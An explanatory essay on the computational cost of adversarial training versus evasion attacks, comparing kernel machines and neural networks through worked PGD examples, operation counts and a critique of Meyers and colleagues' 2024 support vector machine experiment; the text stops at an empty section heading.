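# Does adversarial training cost more, relative to attack, for neural networks than for kernel methods?

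## Attacks, adversarial training and the two kinds of model

Adversarial training defends a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, against people who alter inputs to fool it. The defender produces such altered inputs during training and fits the classifier to get them right. This takes more computation than ordinary training, and the defender may also want to know how much it takes compared with the attack. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, timed both on support vector machines, an older kind of model, and found that defence took much longer. They did not test neural networks, but they wrote that the greater run-time complexity of such networks "suggests that the cost-gap issue is even worse with modern models". Whether they were right depends on how attack and training work on each kind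 of model, and on which computing times are used in the ratio.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda and changed every pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a human eye, but the classifier they were testing now labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

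The attacker works within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, with the size of a change measured by a norm. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single feature, and the Euclidean norm (ℓ₂) is ordinary straight-line distance. Both are rough stand-ins for whether a person would notice the change. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is invisible to people but very large in the Euclidean norm. Researchers use these norms anyway because they define the attacker's problem precisely, as finding a change δ no larger than ε that makes the model err.

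Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way for an attacker who has the model's weights to look for an adversarial example. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss (the number that training reduces) with respect to the input, and moves the input a short way in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes the input outside the budget, the attacker projects it back to the nearest point inside. With the max norm, the attacker usually keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so that every feature moves by the same amount.

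A classifier with two features is enough to show it. Let

f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2,

with class +1 when f is positive and class −1 otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.4) belongs to class +1 and has f = 0.8, so the classifier gets it right. Set the budget at 0.3 in the max norm and the step size at 0.2. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), where y is the true label, the gradient at the starting point is about (−0.62, 0.31). The loss therefore rises if x₁ falls and x₂ grows.

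| | x₁ | x₂ | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| After step 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After step 2, before projection | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| After step 2, with projection | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The second step leaves each feature 0.4 from its starting value, which is over the budget, so the projection cuts both changes back to 0.3. The output is still negative and the attack has succeeded. A third step would end at the same corner.

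On a linear classifier, a single step of the full 0.3 reaches the same point as repeated smaller steps, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues called this single step the fast gradient sign method and noted that it is exactly the worst case for a linear model in the max norm. It lowers the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) shows that the best move in the Euclidean norm follows the gradient itself, scaled to the length of the budget. The largest possible drop is 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67, which leaves f at 0.13. A budget of 0.3 is therefore enough to fool this classifier at this input in the max norm, but not in the Euclidean norm.

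With only two features, the drop is small. With n features whose weights average m in size, it is εmn, which grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in images of several hundred pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% under an attack with ε = 0.25.

Those two error rates correspond to clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack, here 98.4%. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under an attack with a stated budget, here 1%. Strictly, an input counts as robust only if no change within the budget would fool the model, but for most models nobody can check every change. Published robust accuracy figures therefore come from the best attack the researchers ran,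 and a better attack can only lower them.

### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Where ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss small, adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

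The part in square brackets is the inner maximisation. For one example and one setting of the weights, it finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation then searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. The label y stays the same because an altered picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda.

In practice the two parts alternate. For each small batch of examples, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, replaces the examples with the altered versions, and makes one ordinary update to the weights. The worst change shifts whenever the weights do, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Danskin's theorem justifies the method for smooth functions, because the gradient taken at the worst input is a valid direction of descent for the whole problem. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged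 that their networks break the theorem's assumptions, since they aren't smooth and PGD doesn't find the exact maximum, and relied on experiment instead. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the searches ended in many different places with nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case that any gradient-based search would find, though it can't exclude a rare, much worse input within the budget.

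On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network trained with seven PGD steps per update and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy, but ordinary training leaves almost no robust accuracy against PGD. Adversarial training therefore made the network considerably more robust, but it lowered clean accuracy and required more computation.

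The extra computation in adversarial training goes into the inner maximisation, which takes almost no computation for some models. In the linear case above, the worst change has a formula, so the trainer can write down the worst loss without a search, as log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and b is the constant term. How much computation adversarial training takes for a given kind of model depends largely on how close that model comes to having such a formula.

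Adversarial retraining, an older method loosely related to adversarial training, is the defence that Meyers and colleagues timed. They took it from *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016), which was written with spam filters and similar security tools in mind. The defender fits a model in full, attacks it, adds the altered inputs to the training set with the label "malicious", and fits the model again. The loop ends when the attack produces only inputs that are already in the set, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments.

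Li and colleagues proved that this procedure minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss. When the loop stops, the training set contains the worst inputs the attack can find against the current model. The training loss counts all of these, plus the original inputs and any left from earlier rounds, so it can't be smaller than the adversarial loss. The bound holds only for the attack that the defender used, and doesn't cover an attacker with a better search.

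The two defences need quite different amounts of computation. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the model during training and discards each altered input after use, so the training set never grows. Retraining attacks only finished models, but it keeps the altered inputs and does a complete new fit, on more data, in each round. It works with any learning algorithm unmodified, but it can reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) advises choosing the number of rounds with that in mind. Li and colleagues noted, however, that a model fitted by small gradient steps need not start afresh each round, and the difference between the two methods is smaller for such models. The difference is large for support vector machines, which standard software fits from scratch. Timing retraining on one kind of model and adversarial training on another measures two different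 procedures.

### Kernel machines

A kernel machine classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples. Its output is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training examples, the αᵢ are weights that training sets, and K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With two classes, the sign of f gives the answer. Training examples with positive weight pull nearby inputs towards one class and those with negative weight pull them towards the other.

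A very common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²). It equals 1 when the two inputs are identical, about 0.61 when they are a distance σ apart, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The width σ therefore sets how far a stored example's influence reaches.

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola explain this formula in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2008). Every valid kernel is a dot product in a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. The classifier is linear in that space, but its boundary in the original inputs can be as curved as you like. Even with infinitely many dimensions, fitting f only requires choosing n numbers, one for each training example. This is because, by the representer theorem, any solution has the form of the sum above if the training objective is a loss on the training examples plus a penalty that grows with the size of f.

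A support vector machine is a kernel machine that uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). This loss is zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary and beyond the margin. Such examples get a weight of exactly zero and drop out of the sum. The remaining examples, called support vectors, alone determine the classifier's output.

Fitting a support vector machine is a convex problem. Roughly speaking, the objective is shaped like a bowl, so a method that keeps going downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to solve an equivalent "dual" problem with one bounded unknown per training example. Convexity guarantees that the two problems have the same optimal value.

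None of this makes a kernel machine easy to attack or defend. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the output is linear in the weights α but not in the input x, which the attacker changes. Take a machine with one feature, σ = 1, and two stored examples, one at 0 with weight +1 and one at 2 with weight −1. The boundary lies at 1. An attacker who starts at 0.5 can lower the output by increasing x, and crosses the boundary after moving 0.5. At −3 the slope is faint and leads the attacker left, because moving further from the positive example lowers the output towards zero. PGD from there keeps moving away from the boundary, even with a budget large enough to reach it.

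Putting the inner maximisation into the training objective causes a second difficulty. The loss now depends on the model's output at altered inputs, which are not in the training set, and Yadav and colleagues note that the representer theorem then no longer guarantees a solution built from the training examples alone. Earlier researchers avoided this by letting the adversary perturb an example's position in the feature space instead of the raw input. That keeps the problem tractable, but Yadav and colleagues consider this protection often over-conservative, because it guards against changes that no real alteration of the input could produce.

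### Neural networks

A neural network sends the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, often max(0, z). There is usually no shortcut to the best weights. One starts from random values and repeats the update that Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, write as

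φ ← φ − λ ∇R(φ),

where φ stands for all the weights, R is the average loss on the training examples and λ is the size of the step. This is gradient descent. The problem isn't convex, since weights in one layer multiply those in the next, and so nothing guarantees that the final weights are the best ones.

Each update takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. The forward pass computes the loss from the input. The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back to the input, to compute the gradients. For example, in the network f = v · max(0, wx) with w = 0.5, v = 3, input x = 2 and target 1, the hidden value is 1, the output is 3, and the squared error is (3 − 1)² = 4. The error changes at a rate of 4 per unit of output, which gives a gradient of 4 for v and 24 for w. One more multiplication gives a gradient of 6 for the input x.

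Training a neural network uses the gradients for v and w, while an attack uses the gradient for x. A PGD step and a training step are therefore nearly the same computation, and Mucsányi and colleagues count T + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, instead of one, when training includes T attack steps. For kernel machines, the two computations differ. An attack step takes one sweep over the support vectors, since evaluation time is proportional to the number of terms in the sum, according to Hofmann and colleagues, while fitting the model requires solving an optimisation problem over the whole training set.

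### Three costs that "gap" can mean

The claim that defence costs more than attack can refer to three different quantities.

Defence overhead is the computation used in adversarial training divided by the computation used in ordinary training of the same model. The cost gap is the computation used in adversarial training divided by the computation used in an attack. Reporting it requires stating how many inputs the attacker alters. Matching cost is the extra computation a defender needs to restore robust accuracy to its previous level after a given increase in the attacker's computation.

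The following figures are invented. Suppose a neural network and a kernel machine do the same job, and doubling the length of the attack lowers the robust accuracy of each from 50% to 47%. The last row gives the further training each model would need to return to 50%.

| | Neural network | Kernel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 s | 10 s |
| Adversarial training | 800 s | 200 s |
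| Attack on 100 inputs | 2 s | 4 s |
| Defence overhead | 8 | 20 |
| Cost gap, 100 inputs | 400 | 50 |
| Matching cost of a doubled attack | 200 s | 600 s |

The kernel machine has a higher defence overhead than the neural network, and its matching cost is three times as high. The network's cost gap is eight times as large as the kernel machine's.

The first two disagree because the cost gap is the defence overhead multiplied by the ratio of ordinary training cost to attack cost. That gives 8 × 50 = 400 for the network and 20 × 2.5 = 50 for the kernel machine. The second factor has nothing to do with adversarial training. Nearly any model, defended or not, takes longer to train than to attack at a handful of inputs, and a model with a long ordinary training run will show a wide cost gap even if its defence overhead is small. Meyers and colleagues drew their inference from run time, but a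 slower model slows down both training and PGD, since PGD also has to run the model, so run time alone doesn't settle which way the ratio moves.

The cost gap also depends on how many inputs the attacker has. If attacking each input takes 0.02 seconds, the invented network's gap is 40,000 for one input, 400 for 100 inputs and 1 for 40,000 inputs. Two studies that attack different numbers of inputs can therefore report very different gaps for the same model.

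Matching cost is the hardest of the three to measure because it needs robust accuracy as well as time, but the other two ratios don't measure whether the computation spent on defence made the model more robust. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits had 93.2% robust accuracy against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Fifty times the computation therefore lowered accuracy by only 3.9 percentage points. They also found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into giving every input the same class, and that larger networks did better. A defender may thus need a bigger model as well as a longer training run. Defence overhead leaves out the computation added by the bigger model, because it compares two ways of training the same model. In the worst case, no amount of further training restores the lost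 accuracy, and the matching cost is infinite however small the other two ratios are.

Meyers and colleagues switched between these meanings within a paragraph. Right after the sentence about the cost gap, they wrote that regularising a network or modifying its architecture adds run time and does not necessarily offset the attacker's success. The first point is about defence overhead and the second is about matching cost.

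## The support vector machine experiment behind the claim

Meyers and colleagues wanted to try a very large number of attack settings in a fixed amount of computing time, so they needed a model that trains quickly. They used kernel support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries, as neural networks do, and which they expected to train much faster. They treated the run time of these machines as a lower bound on that of larger models. They also deliberately chose easy data, on which all their models should work well, to show that the problems with defence don't come from the difficulty of the task.

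### Data, models and attacks

Meyers and colleagues generated twenty synthetic datasets by combining four feature counts (from 10 to 10,000) with five sample sizes (from 100 to a million). Each dataset consists of two clouds of normally distributed points near opposite corners of a hypercube, a straight-line distance of ten apart. They also used two real datasets: KDD-NSL, which records normal and malicious activity on computer systems, and Truthseeker, which describes benign and malicious Twitter users. They present the results on these two almost entirely as plots.

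The researchers fitted support vector machines with linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels. The linear kernel is the dot product of two inputs and gives a flat boundary. The polynomial kernel raises a dot product to a power, here from 1 to 5. For each kernel, they searched over many settings on a 128-core processor, and they report the average time to fit one model on one core. Attack times are for a single attack.

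Meyers and colleagues used a PGD attack in the max norm, with full knowledge of the model. They tried every combination of eight budgets from 0.001 to 1, five step sizes from 0.0001 to 1, four numbers of iterations from 1 to 1,000, and four batch sizes. They ran each of the 640 combinations on its own core, which is why they call the attack massively parallel. They had scaled every feature to a variance of 1, so the largest budget let the attacker move each feature by up to one standard deviation. They argued that numeric data changed by this much would probably not look suspicious to a person.

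The defence used the retraining loop of Li and colleagues. It ran for 20 rounds at the largest budget, with the training set cut from 100,000 examples to 10,000 because the full set would have taken too long.

### Fast attacks and slow ones

Across the grid, the error an attack caused had a correlation of only 0.18 with the time the attack took, compared with 0.34 for its budget and 0.54 for its step size. The most damaging attacks raised the error to about 90% for the polynomial kernel, 95% for the Gaussian and 100% for the linear. Attacks began to work at a budget of about 0.1 against the linear and polynomial kernels but needed about 0.5 against the Gaussian, which was the most robust of the three without any defence.

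Part of this pattern comes from the grid. With the max norm, a PGD step usually moves each feature by the step size, so an attack can move a feature no further than the step size times the number of iterations. A thousand steps of 0.0001 cover at most 0.1, which is short of a budget of 1. By this count, 60 of the 160 combinations of budget, step size and iterations can't reach their budget. A larger step helps all 60, but the correlations pool them with attacks that do reach the edge of their budget, after which extra iterations are wasted.

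Still, the finding agrees with work on neural networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size stops making progress after a few iterations, and warned against judging an attack by its number of iterations. They built a version that shortens its steps when progress stalls. With the same number of iterations and the better of their two loss functions, it lowered the average robust accuracy of 43 networks to 48.5%, compared with 50.5% for the best fixed-step version.

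Meyers and colleagues took the weak link between an attack's duration and its damage as bad news for the defender, since a quick attack can be as harmful as a slow one. The weak link also helps the defender somewhat, because if an attacker gains little by spending more time, the defender needs little extra effort to match a longer attack.

Even after 20 rounds of retraining, Meyers and colleagues found a strong attack in milliseconds. That time is for a well-chosen attack setting and excludes the search for one. The axes of their attack-time plots run to 30 seconds and more, so a bad setting could take longer than fitting many of the models. An attacker who had to search the whole grid would spend time on the bad settings too. Meyers and colleagues left the search out on both sides, since they also divided the time spent on model selection by the number of models, and an attacker might reuse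 a good setting on many inputs. But they still compared the least time an attacker could spend with an average for the defender.

The paper doesn't report the ratio of defence time to attack time. The time axis of its retraining plot is marked at 0.1 and 1, presumably in seconds. If each round takes about that long, twenty rounds would take between 2 and 20 seconds, which would be hundreds or thousands of times as long as a good attack on a few inputs.

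### What retraining did to the models

Retraining made the Gaussian and polynomial machines more robust with each round but reduced their accuracy on clean inputs. The linear machine kept its clean accuracy but gained only a little robustness. Strong attacks still worked on nearly half of all inputs, and the retrained models remained vulnerable to attacks computed against the original models. Average error on clean inputs rose from 0.02% to roughly 50%.

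That last figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If the average covers all three kernels and the linear one stayed near zero, the other two must have averaged about 75% error, which is worse than chance on two balanced classes. Presumably the average excludes the linear kernel, or the figure is imprecise. The starting error of 0.02% is also doubtful. It implies a clean accuracy of 99.98%, yet the plots of clean accuracy have axes that end near 75%, and a later calculation in the same paper assumes 85%. Retraining clearly harmed the nonlinear models, but the amount of harm is uncertain.

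The way Meyers and colleagues labelled the altered inputs may explain much of the harm. They added all of them to the training set as malicious. That label is correct for a spam filter, where the attacker starts from spam and disguises it. But they describe an attack on labelled inputs in general and don't restrict it to malicious ones, so an altered benign input would get the wrong label. This can't happen in standard adversarial training.

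Meyers and colleagues report perfect classification of the altered inputs in the new training set, but a clean error of about 50%. A classifier that calls everything malicious would produce nearly the same result, since it would get every altered input right and, on balanced classes, half of the clean inputs wrong. The paper doesn't split the errors by class, so we can't be sure that this is what happened. If it is, the fault lies in the labels rather than in training against an attack.

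Meyers and colleagues also contradict themselves about time. They write in the abstract that retraining increases compute time exponentially, but in the discussion of results that it increases training time linearly. The linear claim must be closer to the truth. Suppose each round adds 1,000 altered inputs, the number they used to measure accuracy. The training set then grows from 10,000 examples to 30,000 in 20 rounds. If fitting time rises with the square of the number of examples, the last fit takes nine times as long as the first. For exponential growth, the training set would have to grow by a constant factor in every round. Doubling it each time would give about ten billion examples by the end, too many to fit on that machine.

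### A budget that rules out any defence

A more serious problem is that the budget of one standard deviation per feature is larger than it sounds. Meyers and colleagues measured the standard deviation over both classes together, so it partly reflects the distance between them.

Take one feature, with mean μ₊ in one class and μ₋ in the other, and let the two classes be equally common. Write w² for the average variance within a class. The variance over all the data is then

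s² = w² + ((μ₊ − μ₋)/2)².

Since w² can't be negative, s is at least half the distance between the two means. An attacker with a budget of s can therefore shift every input in each class half-way towards the other class, in all features at once. The two classes then have the same centre. If they also have the same shape, as two normal distributions with equal spread do, they become identical.

No classifier can tell the two classes apart after that. If a classifier assigns a share q of the merged cloud to the first class, it is right on a share q of the altered inputs from the first class and 1 − q of those from the second. These average to one half for any q, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50% at this budget, however long it is trained.

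The budget at which the clouds merge is often much smaller than one standard deviation. If each cloud has a spread of 1 in every direction, for example, the distance of ten between the centres is divided equally among the p features, and the clouds merge at a budget of 5/√(p + 25) standard deviations. If the attacker can alter only malicious inputs, one cloud has to move the full distance, so the budget must be twice as large.

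| Features | Half the distance between means | Standard deviation over all data | Merging budget, both classes altered | Merging budget, only malicious inputs altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.01 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

*Budgets are in standard deviations of the feature over all the data. Meyers and colleagues retrained at a budget of 1.*

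Although the same clouds are impossible to classify under the attack, they are almost perfectly separable without it. The best boundary lies five standard deviations from either centre and misclassifies about three clean inputs in ten million.

This argument assumes the classes are balanced and have the same shape. That was probably close to true of the synthetic data, but it may not be true of KDD-NSL and Truthseeker. Two classes in real data can have the same mean and still differ in other ways, so a classifier might get more than 50% right. An attack such as PGD may also fail to find the perturbation that merges the classes, in which case measured robust accuracy could exceed the true value. Neither point makes the main experiment a sound test of defence.

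Smaller budgets would have been only slightly more informative on this data. Because the spread is equal in every direction, the attacker does best by pushing the clouds towards each other by the full budget in every feature. The best boundary is still the flat one half-way between the centres, so ideal ordinary training would already produce the most robust classifier possible. With 10 features and a budget of 0.1 standard deviations, that classifier would correctly classify more than 99.999% of attacked inputs. On such data, adversarial retraining can at most correct flaws that come from fitting a model to a limited sample.

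No amount of computation could have made retraining succeed in this experiment, so its failure is not evidence that defence takes too much computation. The budget made the matching cost infinite, and would have done so for a neural network or any other model.

The excessive budget probably inflated the training times too. Meyers and colleagues note that retraining blurs the line between the classes, which adds support vectors and slows the fitting. They also quote a rule of thumb that the number of support vectors approaches twice the error rate times the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, an error of 0.02% gives 4 support vectors and an error of 50% gives all 10,000. The rule holds only for large samples, so the real numbers will have differed, but classes that overlap this much are about the worst case for a support vector machine.

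The experiment does support a narrower claim. An attacker who knows the model and has a good setting can fool an undefended support vector machine on a few inputs in much less time than it takes to fit one, and each round of retraining adds another fit. The finding that step size matters also holds, subject to the reservation about the grid. The experiment doesn't provide a usable estimate of the computation needed to make a kernel machine robust at a perturbation budget where robustness is possible.

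### The step to neural networks

Meyers and colleagues make the inference to neural networks in a single sentence in the limitations section, near the end, and add that other research "has already noted this". Run time alone can't support the inference, so it depends heavily on the two works they cite.

One of these is the paper by Croce and Hein, which is about testing defences. They combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 earlier papers. The gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each time, and another attack, which uses only the model's outputs, is allowed 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein report clean and robust accuracy for every model, but they don't report training times or compare the computation needed for training and for attack. The citation may be a mistake, because elsewhere in their paper Meyers and colleagues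 cite Croce and Hein for a method called confidence-calibrated retraining, which belongs to a different entry in their reference list.

Croce and Hein's results bear on matching cost, and they are fairly encouraging for the defender. Under AutoAttack, 13 of the 49 models without random components lost more than ten percentage points of their published robust accuracy, and some fell to almost nothing. But nearly all of the most robust models had been trained with adversarial training or a variant of it. Mądry and colleagues' network for small colour photographs fell from a published 47.0% to 44.0%. The original evaluation of another adversarially trained network used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 steps per image, and found a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack found 52.84% with much less computation. Against a network like that, an attacker gains almost nothing from a large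 increase in effort.

The other cited paper, *Safety-critical computer vision* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2023), is an earlier survey by the same three authors, and it comes closer. They set out to measure the time and cost of both attacks and defences, and rightly say that such measurements are rare in the literature. They trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small colour photographs and a simpler network on handwritten digits, each for 20 passes through the data. They then ran each of eight attacks on 100 images, allowing ten iterations.

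Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), reprints the survey and gives the timings in full. It is a different work from the one of the same title by Mucsányi and colleagues. For the ResNet, the defences took between 1 and 100 seconds of training "per success". The attacks took from several milliseconds to 10 seconds per image, averaging about half a second. The authors concluded that attacks overwhelmingly need less computation than building the model.

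This shows that training a network can take longer than attacking it on one image, as one would expect. It doesn't give the compute gap for adversarial training, because they didn't test that defence. They describe retraining in the survey, but their results cover measures that need less computation, such as adding noise to the images, reducing their colour depth or rounding the model's outputs. A training time "per success" also depends on how many successes one counts, so dividing it by an attack time per image doesn't give a meaningful ratio. It's also unclear what they timed, because they call it training time in the text but prediction time in the caption of the corresponding plot.

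The 2023 survey also has no timings for kernel machines. It uses a support vector machine once, to illustrate what an adversarial example is. Showing that the gap is "even worse" for networks requires measuring it in the same way for both kinds of model, and neither cited paper does this. Meyers and colleagues made a reasonable guess and worded it as a guess, but the claim that others had already noted it is wrong for Croce and Hein and only partly right for the survey.

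In the thesis, Meyers restates the 2024 result in stronger and more general terms, writing that an attacker can find adversarial examples "in linear time", which gives "a distinct advantage over polynomial-time model builders". Meyers also writes that the experiment explains why retraining isn't feasible for models that take a lot of computation to train, which include neural networks. The original paper only suggested this. Two later papers in the thesis do time neural networks, but the restatement is about the support vector machine experiment. The thesis's reprint of the 2024 paper still has the word "exponentially" in its abstract.

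The attack takes time linear in the number of inputs the attacker alters, while training takes time polynomial in the number of examples the defender has, so comparing the two growth rates does not by itself show which takes longer. An attack on a million inputs can take longer than fitting a model to a thousand examples. Meyers and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, writing that attacks would require more computation than model building for very large numbers of adversarial examples.

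## Counting the operations of attack and defence

This section counts operations to compare how much computation attack and defence require. The count is a rough, unpublished derivation that uses several published estimates. It ignores memory, hardware and software efficiency, which all affect measured times.

### Neural networks

Let c be the cost of one forward and one backward pass through a network for a single input. Ordinary training goes through n examples E times, and each complete run through the data is an epoch, so it costs E·n·c. With K attack steps for every example in every epoch, adversarial training needs K + 1 pairs of passes where ordinary training needs one, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) also count in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. An attacker who takes I steps against one input pays I·c. This gives

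adversarial training ≈ E·n·(K + 1)·c

attack on one input ≈ I·c

cost gap for one input ≈ E·n·(K + 1) / I.

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. If the defender trains on a set of this size for 100 epochs with 7 attack steps, and the attacker takes 100 steps, the defender needs 48 million pairs of forward and backward passes and the attacker needs 100. The defender therefore needs 480,000 times as many.

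The number of operations in a pass, c, cancels out of the ratio. In a language model, for example, a forward pass takes about 2ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the input. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses this rule to estimate the computation in adversarial training. A model with ten times as many weights needs about ten times as many operations for every training step and every attack step. A slower model therefore doesn't widen the gap by itself, contrary to what Meyers and colleagues suggested.

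Model size could still affect the ratio indirectly, by changing how many epochs, examples or attack steps are needed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained language models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights to classify text. The larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given robustness, but more computation in total because each round required more. Before any adversarial training, the larger models in one of the two families tested also took more attack steps to fool. Fewer training rounds and longer attacks both reduce the ratio, so on this evidence the gap may narrow as models grow.

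The factor K + 1 is slightly too high because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights, which saves about half of the backward pass. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures computation in units of one forward pass, with about 3 units for an ordinary training step and about 2 for an attack step. With ten attack steps and a loss that compares the outputs for the original and the altered image, the paper's total is 27 units, or nine times ordinary training instead of eleven. On the same scale, adversarial training with the usual loss takes 2K + 3 units per example, and an I-step attack takes 2I. In the worked example, the defence overhead falls from 8 to 5.7, while the cost gap rises a little, to 510,000, because the attacker's computation falls by a larger proportion than the defender's.

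A defender can also make the inner maximisation use less computation than the attack it imitates. Shafahi and colleagues get the input gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights, and they train on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up. If the total number of updates is held fixed, the factor K + 1 disappears and the gap in the example drops to 60,000. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* describes a search on a stand-in for the model that takes less computation to run, with a backward pass that stops at an internal layer. Model size then no longer cancels exactly, because the attacker still has to run passes through the full model, and the difference favours the defender.

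### Kernel machines

For a Gaussian kernel, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is

∇f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (xᵢ − x) / σ².

Each stored example contributes a vector with p components, one per feature. With s stored examples, computing a gradient takes about s·p operations, and an I-step attack on one input takes about I·s·p.

Meyers and colleagues give the number of operations in an attack on m inputs as O(I·m). That counts the steps but leaves out the operations needed to compute the gradient in each step, although they work out elsewhere in the paper that these grow with the number of features. The full count is I·m·s·p, where s is the number of support vectors and p is the number of features. Omitting s matters most, because the number of support vectors grows with the training set, so the attack gets slower as the defender collects more data.

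Their rule of thumb is 2ne support vectors, where e is the error rate, so the attack takes I·m·2ne·p operations. They estimate that training takes on the order of p·n²·e operations. The ratio of training to attack is therefore n/(2·I·m), up to a constant, because the number of features and the error rate cancel. Doubling the training set doubles this ratio, whereas it would quadruple if the number of attack operations were fixed.

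The number of operations needed to fit a kernel machine depends on the solver. With a squared loss, fitting means solving n linear equations in n unknowns, which takes about n³/3 operations with the standard exact method. Support vector machines involve a different optimisation problem, but according to Meyers and colleagues, the operations for a naive solution also grow with the cube of the number of support vectors.

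Suppose the defender uses adversarial retraining, that each round adds n altered inputs, and that the model stores all of its training examples. After R rounds the defender has fitted models to n, 2n and so on up to (R + 1)n examples. The costs add up to (n³/3) times the sum of the first R + 1 cubes. An attack on the final model costs I·(R + 1)·n·p, so the gap is

n²·(R + 1)·(R + 2)² / (12·I·p).

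With the same numbers as for the network, the kernel machine's gap is about 69,000 after one round, a seventh of the network's, and 6.1 million after ten, nearly thirteen times the network's. It overtakes the network's gap in the fourth round.

Those figures cover only the fits. The defender must also find the altered inputs, and a 100-step search for each one adds n·R/2 to the gap. A better solver also changes the gap. Meyers and colleagues note that training a support vector machine takes at least on the order of n² dot products, or n²·p operations, and the table includes a solver that needs no more than this.

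| Retraining rounds | Fits only, cubic solver | Fits only, quadratic solver | Search for altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69,000 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 689,000 | 6,600 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 6.1 million | 27,600 | 300,000 |
| 20 | 39 million | 94,600 | 600,000 |

*Each entry is a cost divided by the cost of a 100-step attack on one input. The network's gap is 480,000.*

With the quadratic solver, most of the defender's computation goes into the search. The kernel machine's total passes the network's only in the fifteenth round, which is within the 5 to 20 rounds that retraining took in Li and colleagues' experiments. Practical solvers usually fall between the two columns.

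The entries for fits are also too high by a constant factor, because a kernel gradient takes closer to 4·s·p operations if additions and multiplications are counted separately, as they are in n³/3. Dividing those two columns by four moves the crossings a few rounds later but doesn't remove them.

The ranking is just as sensitive to the network's settings. Training for 10 epochs instead of 100 would cut its gap to 48,000, below that of the kernel machine after one round with the cubic solver. The ranking also depends on the number of examples, n, because the network's gap grows in proportion to n and the cubic solver's in proportion to n². With 6,000 examples instead of 60,000, the network's gap would be 48,000, and the kernel machine's fits would come to about 690 after one round. Either model can therefore have the smaller gap, depending on settings that have little to do with how hard it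 is to defend.

### Approximate kernel solvers

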